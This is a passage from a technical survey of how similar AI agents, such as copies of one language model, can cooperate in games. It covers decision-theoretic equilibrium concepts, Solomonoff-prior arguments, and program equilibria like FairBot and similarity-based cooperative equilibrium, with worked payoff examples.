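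Meulemans and colleagues also built an alternative, the *Reflective Universal Inductor*. Its oracle answers questions about a single predictor, which is a weighted average over all programs of a certain kind. Those programs can consult the oracle about the predictor, so the predictor's forecasts account for agents that use the same forecasts. The team proved that a consistent predictor of this kind exists, but they do not know whether there is only one.

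| | Reflective oracle | Reflective Universal Inductor |
|---|---|---|
| **Question it answers** | Does this program output 1 with probability above p? | Does the shared predictor give the next bit probability above p? |
| **Programs that never finish** | May assign their missing probability to either output | Leaves it out of the prediction |
| **Questions per output bit** | Unlimited, so agents can plan over an endless future | Limited, so agents plan only a certain number of steps ahead |
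| **Agents' priors** | Can differ | The same for all |

The second construction is closer to a trained prediction model, which outputs forecasts directly rather than answers to questions about other programs. The first suits agents from different developers better, because they are unlikely to start from the same prior.

### Why simple worlds contain similar agents

So far the agent's prior belief that it might face a copy has been an arbitrary number. Meulemans and colleagues try to derive it from Occam's razor. The *Solomonoff prior* gives a universe whose shortest program is K bits long a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. The program for a universe with two copies of an agent needs to include the agent's program only once, plus an instruction to run it twice, while the program for a universe with two unrelated agents needs to include both agents' programs.

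Suppose the agent's program is 1,000 bits long and an instruction to repeat it takes 10 bits. A universe with two copies of the agent then has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰, while a universe with the agent and a particular unrelated agent of the same length has a weight of about 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Meulemans and colleagues proved that the Solomonoff prior always links policies to environments in this way, whatever programming language is used to measure the lengths, and that the degree of functional similarity can be as large as you like.

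A copy's shorter description does not by itself justify a high α, the prior probability of facing a copy. The copy is far more probable than any particular stranger, but there are many possible strangers, and their weights add up to as much as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Against all of them together, the odds of a copy may be only 1 to 2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. An agent with these beliefs would start by defecting. Under this prior, the odds depend on how long it takes to say "the same again" and not on how complicated the agent is, so even a complex agent need not find it incredible that it has met a copy. If the other agent matched its moves eleven times, and a stranger had an even chance of matching each one, the odds of a copy would rise to 2 to 1.

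The theorem is similarly limited, because it shows only that some policies and environments are strongly linked, and the first proof uses a contrived family of them. A second theorem extends the result to programs that share a subroutine, if an observer could identify the subroutine from the programs' behaviour. Neither theorem determines how large q_C − q_D will be when two actual agents meet.

### From the ideal agent to language models

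No computer can run these ideal agents, because they rely on a reflective oracle, which is not computable. Leike and colleagues did prove that a *limit computable* one exists, so a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody can tell from the guesses when they have settled. Exact Bayesian updating over so many hypotheses is also far from feasible. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical approximation to violate the grain of truth, and nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain.

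The agents must also all use the same oracle, which gives them what Meulemans and colleagues call "precomputed consistency". Where several sets of mutual predictions would be consistent, the oracle has already picked one for all the agents. Agents from two companies have no shared oracle when they first meet, so their predictions may be reasonable individually but inconsistent with each other.

Current language models resemble one part of the theory. They learn to predict sequences that contain both an agent's perceptions and its actions, so a single network models both the agent and its environment. The network can forecast another agent's action without following an endless chain of mutual prediction, because it returns an answer after a fixed amount of computation. If the forecast is poor, the model can reason explicitly through a few levels of mutual prediction. This adds no new information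 about the other agent, but it may bring the forecast closer to what the model's existing information supports.

A trained network differs from the ideal agent in two ways. First, developers fit the network to huge batches of separate episodes, whereas the ideal agent updates its beliefs over one continuous life. It is an open question whether the result approximates Bayesian prediction with a preference for simple worlds. Second, later reinforcement learning usually adjusts the model towards whatever earned reward in the past, without using the model's predictions to plan. A model could therefore have a good estimate of what its own choice reveals about a copy and still not use that estimate when choosing.

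## Which outcomes are stable among agents that count the correlation?

When every agent in a game treats its own choice as evidence about the others' choices, Nash equilibrium does not reliably predict which outcomes are stable. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs, but these agents do not expect the others to keep theirs. Game theorists have proposed several replacements, which differ mainly in what a player assumes the others would do if it acted differently.

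### Correlated signals in Chicken

The best-known equilibrium concept for correlated actions is the *correlated equilibrium*, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The correlation comes from signals that the players receive before they act. Take Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, works through the concept with Aumann's payoffs:

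| | Co-player swerves | Co-player goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Agent goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the three Nash equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3, so they crash one time in nine and each gets an average payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67.

Suppose a device, like a traffic light, picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both drivers swerve, only the first swerves, or only the second does. It shows each driver only their own move.

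- A driver whose signal is "straight" knows that the other's signal is "swerve". Obeying pays 7 and disobeying pays 6.
- A driver whose signal is "swerve" considers both signals equally likely for the other. Obeying pays (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and disobeying pays (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

Neither driver gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium, and each driver averages 5. A device that picks "both swerve" half the time and each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time raises the average to 5.25, the most that any correlated equilibrium can give both drivers.

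The same method fails in the running game. Suppose the device always sends both agents the same signal. An agent told to cooperate knows that its co-player has been told the same and will obey, so it gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If the signals match less reliably, and the co-player cooperates with some probability r, the agent expects 2r − 1 from cooperating and 2r from defecting, so it still defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium, however closely the signals match, because an agent that considers disobeying assumes that its co-player will still act on the signal it has already received.

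Some learning algorithms reach correlated equilibria without any device. An algorithm has no *swap regret* if, in the long run, it could not have earned noticeably more per round by replacing every use of one action with another. When all players use such algorithms, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. The regret calculation also holds the other players' past moves fixed, so these learners end up defecting in the running game. The pricing algorithms and Q-learners discussed earlier could keep cooperating only because they did not learn what the actions they didn't choose would have earned.

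### Letting a deviation carry news

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn kept Aumann's correlated actions but changed the comparison. Let p be a joint probability distribution over both players' actions, and let u(i, k) be a player's payoff when it takes action i and its co-player takes action k. For every action i that the player takes with positive probability, and every alternative j, the two concepts require:

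- **Correlated equilibrium:** Σ_k p(k | i) · u(i, k) ≥ Σ_k p(k | i) · u(j, k)
- **Dependency equilibrium:** Σ_k p(k | i) · u(i, k) ≥ Σ_k p(k | j) · u(j, k)

The same must hold for the co-player. On the right-hand side, a player in a correlated equilibrium evaluates j using the probabilities conditional on i, whereas a player in a *dependency equilibrium* uses those conditional on j, as EDT recommends.

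In the running game, a player that sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects must expect the same conditional payoff from both actions, so 2q_C − 1 = 2q_D. The difference q_C − q_D is therefore 1/2, the threshold from the first section. Spohn finds one such equilibrium for every rate of cooperation x between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5, for example, both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 1/8. Each player earns x on average, so these equilibria range from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In another family of solutions, the players cooperate at different rates and share a total of one point, sometimes unequally.

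At the two ends of the range, each player takes only one action, so the distribution does not determine what the other action would reveal. Spohn defines this using a limit of distributions in which every action has some probability, a method that Meulemans and colleagues later used for embedded agents. He proves that a pair of definite actions is a dependency equilibrium whenever each player does at least as well in it as in some Nash equilibrium. In his proof, the players nearly always choose that pair and rarely play the Nash equilibrium instead. An unusual action is then a sign that they are in the Nash equilibrium, where the player does no better. In Chicken, this makes it stable for both drivers to swerve and get 6 each, which is more than any signalling device can achieve.

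Because of this freedom, the concept of dependency equilibrium rules out very little. Portakal and Sturmfels (2022) show in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* that the equations defining these equilibria typically describe a curve when two players have two actions each, and a four-dimensional set when three players do. The same games usually have only finitely many Nash equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies an intermediate concept, in which a graph specifies which players' actions may depend on each other.

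Some dependency equilibria are also worse than any Nash equilibrium. Counting the correlation helps agents only when there is something better for them to do together. If the two identical delivery agents from earlier always choose the same road, they meet in a traffic jam every day. Each expects 0 from either road, so neither has a reason to change, and the outcome is a dependency equilibrium.

### What if everyone did the same?

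In the economist John Roemer's *Kantian equilibrium*, players consider only deviations that everybody makes together. *Kant-Q* (2026) defines a *simple Kantian equilibrium* for symmetric games, where all players have the same actions and face the same payoffs, as the action that each player would most like all of them to play. In the running game this is cooperation, since each player gets 1 if everyone cooperates and 0 if no one does.

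Roemer proved that a simple Kantian equilibrium of a strictly monotone game is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome helps one player without hurting another. A game is strictly monotone if raising one player's action always helps the others or always hurts them. This is true of the running game, where an agent always gains from its co-player's cooperation, but not of the game between the delivery agents, who each get 0 if they take the same road.

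Even when players want to match, the right solution may be a shared procedure rather than a shared action. Suppose a couple want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) suggests that they toss one coin and both follow the result. That seems a fair example of doing as one would have the other do, and it works better than Roemer's mixed solution, in which each randomises separately. The coin works like Aumann's signalling device. To cover shared procedures like this one, the paper proposes a broader definition in which players choose programs.

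### What could a translucent player believe?

Halpern and Pass do not specify what players believe would happen if they deviated, and ask which strategies at least one such belief could justify. Their translucent players, like those in the first section, may think that other players would notice a change of plan and respond to it.

Ruling out a strategy for these players requires a stricter test than ordinary dominance, because they need not compare payoffs within a column of the table. One strategy *minimax dominates* another if its worst possible payoff is higher than the other's best. In the running example, defecting can yield as little as 0 and cooperating can yield as much as 1, so defecting does not minimax dominate cooperating.

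The test does rule out strategies in some games. Suppose two players each name a number from 1 to 10. Both score the lower number, and if the numbers differ, the player who named the higher one gets an extra half point. Naming 1 always gives 1 point, while any other number gives at least 1.5, so no belief can justify naming 1. Once both players have discarded 1, naming 2 gives 2 points and any higher number gives at least 2.5. Repeating this argument eliminates every number except 10.

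Halpern and Pass proved that the strategies surviving this process are exactly those that players might choose if all are rational, all believe that the others would stay rational even if they themselves switched strategies, and so on. In an equilibrium, each player must also get at least the payoff it could guarantee itself. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both qualify in the running example. An outcome with only one cooperator does not, because the cooperator gets −1 and could have guaranteed itself 0 by defecting.

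So translucency makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it likely. Whether an agent should expect its co-player to notice a switch depends on facts about the two agents, such as whether one can read the other's reasoning. These facts are not part of the equilibrium concept.

### Beliefs that experience does not contradict

Long experience can correct some beliefs about co-players. Meulemans and colleagues define a *subjective embedded equilibrium* by two conditions:

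1. Each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, and the agent updates those beliefs on each action it considers.
2. Each agent's beliefs give the correct probabilities for everything that actually happens.

Embedded Bayesian agents, which predict their own actions along with everyone else's, provably get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. This holds in games that repeat forever and where every agent sees all past moves, provided the agents' beliefs satisfy the grain of truth and give every action some probability. Then, for any margin ε, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, every agent's predictions for the rest of the game are within ε of the truth. If agents see only part of what happens, they approach a correlated version of the equilibrium, because their private histories work like the signals from Aumann's device.

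The theorem does not guarantee cooperation. In the previous section, two identical agents defected forever because they initially thought it too unlikely that they were facing a copy. Their mutual defection is also a subjective embedded equilibrium. Neither agent ever cooperates, so neither finds out whether the other would have cooperated too. The second condition doesn't rule this out, because it covers only what the agents actually do.

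Unlike the subjective version, the *embedded equilibrium* requires the agents to agree on what untaken actions would imply. They all know and use the same probability distribution q over the ways their policies might be related. If the policies are unrelated under q, Nash equilibria qualify. If q makes it nearly certain that two agents share a policy, as when one developer deploys both, mutual cooperation qualifies in the twin prisoner's dilemma and mutual defection does not.

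Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective equilibria lead to behaviour that no embedded equilibrium produces. By contrast, Kalai and Lehrer showed that in repeated games with public moves, ordinary Bayesian players whose beliefs fit what they see behave as they would in some Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove a comparable result for embedded agents only if all the agents hold identical beliefs. That assumption suits copies of one model much better than agents from competing developers.

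### One number for similarity

Kundu and colleagues replace all these beliefs with a single number, b. Their model, which applies to symmetric games, is meant to capture how language models reason when they learn how similar a co-player is. When everyone plays strategy s, a player considering a switch to s′ assumes that each co-player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise stay with s. If no switch raises the player's expected payoff under this assumption, everyone playing s is a *b-similarity equilibrium*.

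When b is 0, the co-players never join in a deviation, and the definition reduces to a Nash equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. When b is 1, they always join in, so the stable strategies are those that give everyone the highest payoff when all use them.

The calculation for the running game takes two steps.

- **Starting from mutual defection,** each player gets 0. A player that switches to cooperating gets 1 if its co-player joins in and −1 if it doesn't, which averages b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1. Switching pays if b is above 1/2.
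- **Starting from mutual cooperation,** each player gets 1. A player that switches to defecting gets 0 if its co-player joins in and 2 if it doesn't, which averages 2(1 − b). Switching pays if b is below 1/2.

Mutual defection is the only stable outcome when b is below 1/2, and mutual cooperation is the only one when b is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. These results match the first section because q_C − q_D equals b from either starting point. Starting from mutual defection, the co-player cooperates with probability b if the player cooperates and 0 if it defects. Starting from mutual cooperation, those probabilities are 1 and 1 − b.

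Like that difference, b is not a rate of past agreement, so an agent that learns its co-player matched 95% of its answers on a test still has to decide what this implies about b.

Some prisoner's dilemmas have no single threshold. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the first section, the same method gives an equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b). The players start to cooperate some of the time when b passes 1/4, and they always cooperate only when b reaches 2/3.

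### Larger groups and safer choices

In a public goods game, n players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pot. The pot is multiplied by m, a number between 1 and n, and everybody gets an equal share. Each contribution therefore returns m/n to every player, including the one who made it. A player that switches to contributing expects (n − 1)b others to join in, so it gains

(m/n) × (1 + (n − 1)b) − 1.

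This is positive when

**b > (n − m)/(m(n − 1)).**

Full contribution is the only stable outcome above that value, and zero contribution is the only one below it. With three players and a multiplier of 1.5, the threshold is 1.5/(1.5 × 2) = 1/2. Larger groups need more similarity, but not much more, since with the same multiplier the threshold is about 0.66 for a hundred players and approaches 1/m, or 2/3, as the group grows.

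Full contribution can be stable even when some players are more similar than others. Kundu and colleagues show that it is stable whenever each player's similarities to the others add up to at least n/m − 1. In the three-player example this threshold is 1, so a player would keep contributing if one co-player were an exact copy and the other a complete stranger. Full contribution by the group is stable only if every player meets the threshold, and the stranger may not.

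In the Stag Hunt, similarity removes a bad equilibrium rather than creating a good one as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. Two hunters can each catch a hare alone, worth 3, or try for a stag, which is worth 5 to each if both try and nothing to a hunter who tries alone. Even without similarity, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to hunt stag and another for both to hunt hare. A hare hunter that switches to stag expects 5b, which is better than 3 once b exceeds 3/5. Stag hunting is stable at every value of b, so above 3/5 it is the only equilibrium.

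### Where similarity falls short

Kundu and colleagues use harsher payoffs for Chicken than Aumann did. Each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash, and if only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. At equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability

**(1 − b)/(10(1 + b)).**

This is 10% when b is 0, about 3.3% when b is 0.5, and 0 only when b is 1. If both drivers were certain to swerve, one of them could gain by going straight with a small probability e. The gain is (1 − b)e, which comes from the cases where the other driver does not make the same switch. If the other driver does, each draws its own random number, so both go straight only with probability e². For a small enough e, the gain outweighs the risk of a crash.

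This result depends on the payoffs. In Kundu and colleagues' version, a driver that goes straight alone takes one point from the other, so their total stays the same. In Aumann's version, going straight alone lowers the total from 12 to 9, so drivers who both sometimes go straight lose on average even when they don't crash. Applying the same definition to Aumann's payoffs gives a probability of going straight of (1 − 4b)/(3(1 + b)), which reaches 0 when b is only 1/4.

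For some values of b, a game may have no equilibrium of this kind. Suppose b is 0.45 in Kundu and colleagues' version of the Traveler's Dilemma, where two sellers each pick a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2.

1. If both charge 2, a seller that jumps to 5 earns 5 when the other joins in and 0 when it doesn't. That averages 2.25, which is better than 2.
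2. If both charge 5, a seller that cuts its price to 4 earns 4 when the other joins in and 6 when it doesn't. That averages 5.1, which is better than 5.
3. The prices in between fail too, because a small cut pays whenever b is below 1/2. Randomising between prices doesn't help either.

There is no equilibrium for any b between 2/5 and 1/2. Above 2/3, the only equilibrium is for both sellers to charge 5.

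Another of their examples has no equilibrium for any b strictly between 0 and 1. It is a form of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 2, a loss −2 and a tie 1. If both players always choose rock, each earns 1. A player that switches to paper earns 2 if the other stays with rock and 1 if the other switches too, so it does better on average by switching. If both players randomise, wins and losses cancel out on average and they earn points only from ties. A player then gains by committing to a single action, because the two are sure to tie if the other does the same.

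Equilibria do exist for every b in symmetric games with two players and two actions, and in symmetric two-player games where both always receive the same payoff. When there is an equilibrium, Kundu and colleagues can also limit how bad it is. Let R be the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. If a player considers switching to the strategy that would be best for everyone to share, all n − 1 co-players join in with probability bⁿ⁻¹. Otherwise the player ends up at most R below that best shared payoff. Since the switch doesn't pay at equilibrium, each player must already be getting at least

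**best shared payoff − R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹).**

In the running game R is 3, so with b = 0.9 the bound guarantees each player at least 0.7, though each actually gets 1. The guarantee weakens quickly as more players join, because they all have to switch together. With ten players and b = 0.9, the possible shortfall is 61% of R. In many games the best shared strategy becomes the only equilibrium once b is close enough to 1, so there is no shortfall. Chicken with the harsher payoffs is an exception.

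### Copies as one forgetful player

A game between exact copies can also be described as a game with a single forgetful player. Suppose one agent acts for two companies in the running game, first for one and then for the other. It sees the same input both times and cannot remember whether it has already acted. Game theorists call this *absentmindedness*, an extreme form of *imperfect recall*.

Kundu and colleagues point out two ways to evaluate a change of strategy here, such as when an agent that has been defecting considers cooperating.

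- **CDT** changes only the present decision. The company it is acting for gives up 1 point and gets nothing back, so its payoff falls from 0 to −1.
- **EDT** changes the decision on every such occasion. The company gives up 1 point and gets 2 from the other occasion, so its payoff rises from 0 to 1.

The number b interpolates between the two, since it is the probability that the other decision changes as well.

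CDT and EDT can differ even when the forgetful player has only one goal. Suppose the agent plays both sides of the Stag Hunt and wants the highest total. Choosing hare twice earns 6. Changing one choice to stag lowers the total to 3, so a CDT agent that expects to choose hare on one side will also choose it on the other. Changing both raises the total to 10, so an EDT agent that treats the choices as correlated will choose stag. In the running prisoner's dilemma example, an agent that wanted the highest total would cooperate under either theory, because each act of cooperation raises the total by 1. Copies that share a goal therefore don't need to count the correlation to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but they may still need to count it to stop choosing hare in a Stag Hunt.

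*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) studies how hard it is to compute both kinds of equilibrium, as well as Nash equilibria, in games whose players forget. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that the CDT and EDT versions coincide in single-player games if the player is never absentminded, even if it forgets other things. The theories can disagree only if the player may face what looks like the same decision more than once in a single play. For copies, it therefore matters whether their inputs are the same. If each copy's prompt states which company it works for, the copies face two different decisions, and the forgetful-player argument no longer shows that changing one copy's decision changes the other's.

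### Stable, but rational?

An equilibrium concept can predict what agents will do without showing that they are right to do it. Kundu and colleagues present their concept as a description of behaviour. They doubt that they could settle whether an ideal agent should follow it, since a causal decision theorist would not. Whichever decision theory is correct, a developer can still use the model to predict how agents that count the correlation will behave.

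Critics make the stronger charge that these players are engaging in magical thinking. The players choose without contact, so a player who expects the other to match its cooperation seems to believe in an influence it doesn't have. Spohn first put his idea of dependency equilibria aside because he doubted that it made sense. He later conceded that they "seem to be causal nonsense", since each player's action would apparently have to influence the other's.

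In a later paper, also called *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus reply that correlation requires only a common cause. A player's beliefs and desires cause its choice, and earlier dealings between the players can shape the beliefs and desires of both. In the original story, for example, the two prisoners have long committed crimes together. Two instances of a language model share their training, which can likewise shape the choices of both.

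A causalist can answer that a deliberating player should treat its choice as an intervention, cut off from its usual causes. Spohn and colleagues think this gets decision theory wrong, because the theory itself explains an action by the agent's beliefs and desires. They see no reason for a player to exempt its own choice from the causes it recognises in everyone else's choices.

This is a good answer to the charge of magical thinking, but it doesn't show that the players should cooperate. The smoking lesion is a common cause too, and the tickle defence applies whenever players can observe the beliefs and desires they share. Spohn holds that the players are free either to break their entanglement and defect or to maintain it and cooperate. A causalist would ask why anyone should maintain it when defection still dominates.

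## Can agents cooperate by observing how alike they are?

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) has a reason to cooperate if its co-player can observe how alike the two agents are and acts on what it observes. Suppose two developers each write a policy, and each policy receives some information about the other before it moves. If one developer changes their policy, the other policy observes something different and may act differently. This effect is causal, so a developer who follows CDT takes it into account when choosing a policy.

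Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that ordinary game theory applies to the developers' choice without settling which decision theory an agent should use. The test for a Nash equilibrium holds the other developer's policy fixed, but a fixed policy can still produce different actions for different observations. This approach works only if the policies are binding, because a CDT agent that could still change its move after the co-player had read its policy would defect. It also leaves open how an agent should reason for itself, since the developers do the strategic thinking.

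### Programs that read each other

At most, a policy could observe the co-player's entire source code. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds that each use an open-source AI system to allocate $10,000. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar, whichever fund pays for it, and each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar. If both clean their own streets, each fund gets 30,000 units, and if both pay for climate work, each gets 40,000. But each fund does better by cleaning its own streets whatever the other does, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

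In a *program game*, each developer submits a program that receives the other program's code and then chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game. Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 all described the same program for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The table shows the payoffs in the running game when developers choose among this copy checker and two programs that ignore the other program's code.

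| | Copy checker | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy checker** | +1, +1 | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Always cooperate** | −1, +2 | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
| **Always defect** | 0, 0 | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both developers submit the copy checker, each gets 1. Neither gains by switching, because the copy checker defects against any other program, which then gets 0 at most. Both submitting the program that always defects is still an equilibrium too.

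Checks of this kind can support many other outcomes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's *folk theorem*: a program equilibrium exists for any payoffs the players could produce by acting independently, provided each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. The minimax payoff in the running game is 0.

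The copy checker is fragile, though. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld told Filan (2026) that an extra space in one program is enough to make both defect. Different wording also makes both defect, even when the programs express the same idea, as with "If the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Developers who can talk beforehand could agree on the exact text, but the two charitable funds would probably need different code anyway, because they support different causes.

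### Cooperating on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the co-player's code, that the co-player will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

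The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. They cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, although Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report that most computer science graduate students expect such programs to defect. The argument that they cooperate relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

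1. The code shows that each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other one does.
2. A proof of S would prove that each program cooperates. Both programs would then find the proof they need and cooperate, so S would be true. The proof system can work this out from the code, so it can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true".
3. According to Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S itself.
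4. So S has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Step 3 relies on Löb's argument, which uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if L has a proof, then S is true". Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Combined with L, this gives a proof of S, so S is true by step 2. Therefore, if L has a proof, S is true. This is what L means, so we have proved L, and it follows that S is true. The proof system can go through this reasoning itself, so it proves S.

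The result depends on which action the programs need a proof for. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the co-player defects. By the same theorem, two of these programs defect against each other, even though each sounds more generous than FairBot.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) analyzed what happens when this program meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and each proof into one of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, and the apparently generous program cooperates and gets −1.

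FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 1 when it could earn 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the co-player would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the program that always cooperates.

Proof-based programs don't need identical code to cooperate. Two FairBots can cooperate even if their developers used different programming languages. But the proof searches may take too long to be practical, as Barasz and colleagues acknowledge. It may also be impossible to prove much about a large neural network's output, which makes the method hard to apply to today's AI agents.

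### Simulations that end

Running the co-player's program is easier than proving something about it, but if each program begins by running the other, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018) solved this in *Robust program equilibrium* with εGroundedFairBot, the simulating program from the first section, which cooperates with a small probability ε without running the other program.

When two of these programs meet, one simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on until a simulated program happens to cooperate without running a simulation. Each program in the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate. If ε is 1%, this takes 99 nested simulations on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulation replacing the previous round.

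To check that this is an equilibrium of the running game, suppose a developer submits a program that cooperates with probability p against ϵGroundedFairBot. ϵGroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, so the developer expects

2(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

This rises with p whenever ε is below 1/2, so the developer does best to cooperate every time. With ε at 1%, a program that always defects gets 0.02 and one that always cooperates gets 1. ϵGroundedFairBot's probability of cooperating rises by 1 − ε, or 0.99, as p goes from 0 to 1. Cooperating is best only if this increase exceeds 1/2, the same threshold that applied to q_C − q_D in the first section, but here the developer *causes* the increase by choosing p.

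With three players, each program must simulate two others. Each simulation then leads to almost two more on average, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations go. With this shared randomness, simulating programs can support any achievable payoffs that give each player more than its minimax payoff. Without it, they cannot support some of the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem.

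### When each policy sees only a number

Developers rarely reveal everything about their agents. Even if they did, each neural network would have to take in another network that might be as large as itself. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, therefore studied policies that see only a single number, which measures how different the two policies are. Their game, which we will call a difference game, has three steps:

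1. Each developer submits a policy, which specifies an action, or probabilities of actions, for every difference value it might see.
2. A difference function compares the two policies and gives each of them a value, usually with some random noise.
3. The policies act, and the developers receive the payoffs of the original game.

Suppose each player cooperates when the value it observes is at most its threshold. That value is |t₁ − t₂| + Z, where t₁ and t₂ are the two players' thresholds and Z is noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each player. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, each player observes 1/4 + Z. The player with threshold 1/2 cooperates when Z is at most 1/4, which happens a quarter of the time. The player with threshold 3/4 cooperates when Z is at most 1/2, which happens half the time.

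If both thresholds are 1, the players always cooperate and each gets 1. Suppose one developer lowers their threshold by an amount d, up to 1/2. Their agent now cooperates with probability 1 − 2d, because its threshold has fallen by d and the value it sees has risen by d. The co-player's threshold has not changed, so it cooperates with probability 1 − d. In the running game, the developer who made the change expects

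2(1 − d) − (1 − 2d) = 1,

exactly as before. The table shows what happens when one developer chooses other thresholds and the co-player keeps a threshold of 1.

| Agent's threshold | Agent cooperates | Co-player cooperates | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 100% | 75% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 25% | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

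No threshold gives a developer a payoff above 1, so (1, 1) is a Nash equilibrium, but a weak one, because a developer could lower its threshold to 0.5 without reducing its payoff. For every two percentage points the agent cuts from its own cooperation, the co-player cuts one, which is exactly the break-even ratio in the running game. If cooperating gave the co-player 3 points instead of 2, lowering the threshold to 0.75 would reduce the developer's payoff from 2 to 1.75.

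The players may also settle on less cooperation. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show that any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium here, and that the players cooperate more at higher thresholds. Any pair of thresholds at 0 or below is also an equilibrium, where nobody cooperates.

The shape of the noise also limits cooperation. If the noise has a single peak and can take any value, as with a normal distribution, the shared threshold in the running game cannot lie above the peak. Above it, an agent that slightly lowers its threshold reduces its own cooperation by more than twice as much as its co-player's, so the agent benefits. With normally distributed noise, the two players can therefore cooperate at most half the time.

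### Which outcomes a difference signal can support

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved a folk theorem for two-player difference games. A pair of strategies in the original game, possibly randomised, is the result of an equilibrium under some difference function if and only if each player gets at least its minimax payoff. The theorem requires that developers can submit any threshold policy, including ones that switch between randomised strategies. A signal with two values, 0 and 1, is enough.

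The proof uses a specific policy for each player. Each policy plays its part of the desired outcome when it receives a 0 and holds the other player to its minimax payoff when it receives a 1. The difference function returns 0 if the developers submit exactly these two policies and 1 otherwise. In the running game, this could support an outcome where one player always cooperates and the other cooperates two thirds of the time, for payoffs of 1/3 and 4/3.

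That function hardly measures similarity, since it returns 0 for two different policies and may return 1 for two copies. The theorem therefore shows only what *some* signal could support, and a natural measure of similarity might not support the same.

A second theorem uses more natural signals and applies to symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, as in the running game. The difference function must treat the players alike and give copies the lowest values. Each developer must also be able to make their policy look as different as possible from the other's while having it play any strategy. Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that can't be replaced by another that is better for one player and no worse for the other. If the payoffs were unequal, the developer getting less could gain by submitting a copy of the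 other's policy. A natural similarity signal therefore rules out the unequal outcomes that full access to source code allows.

### Teaching neural networks to use the signal

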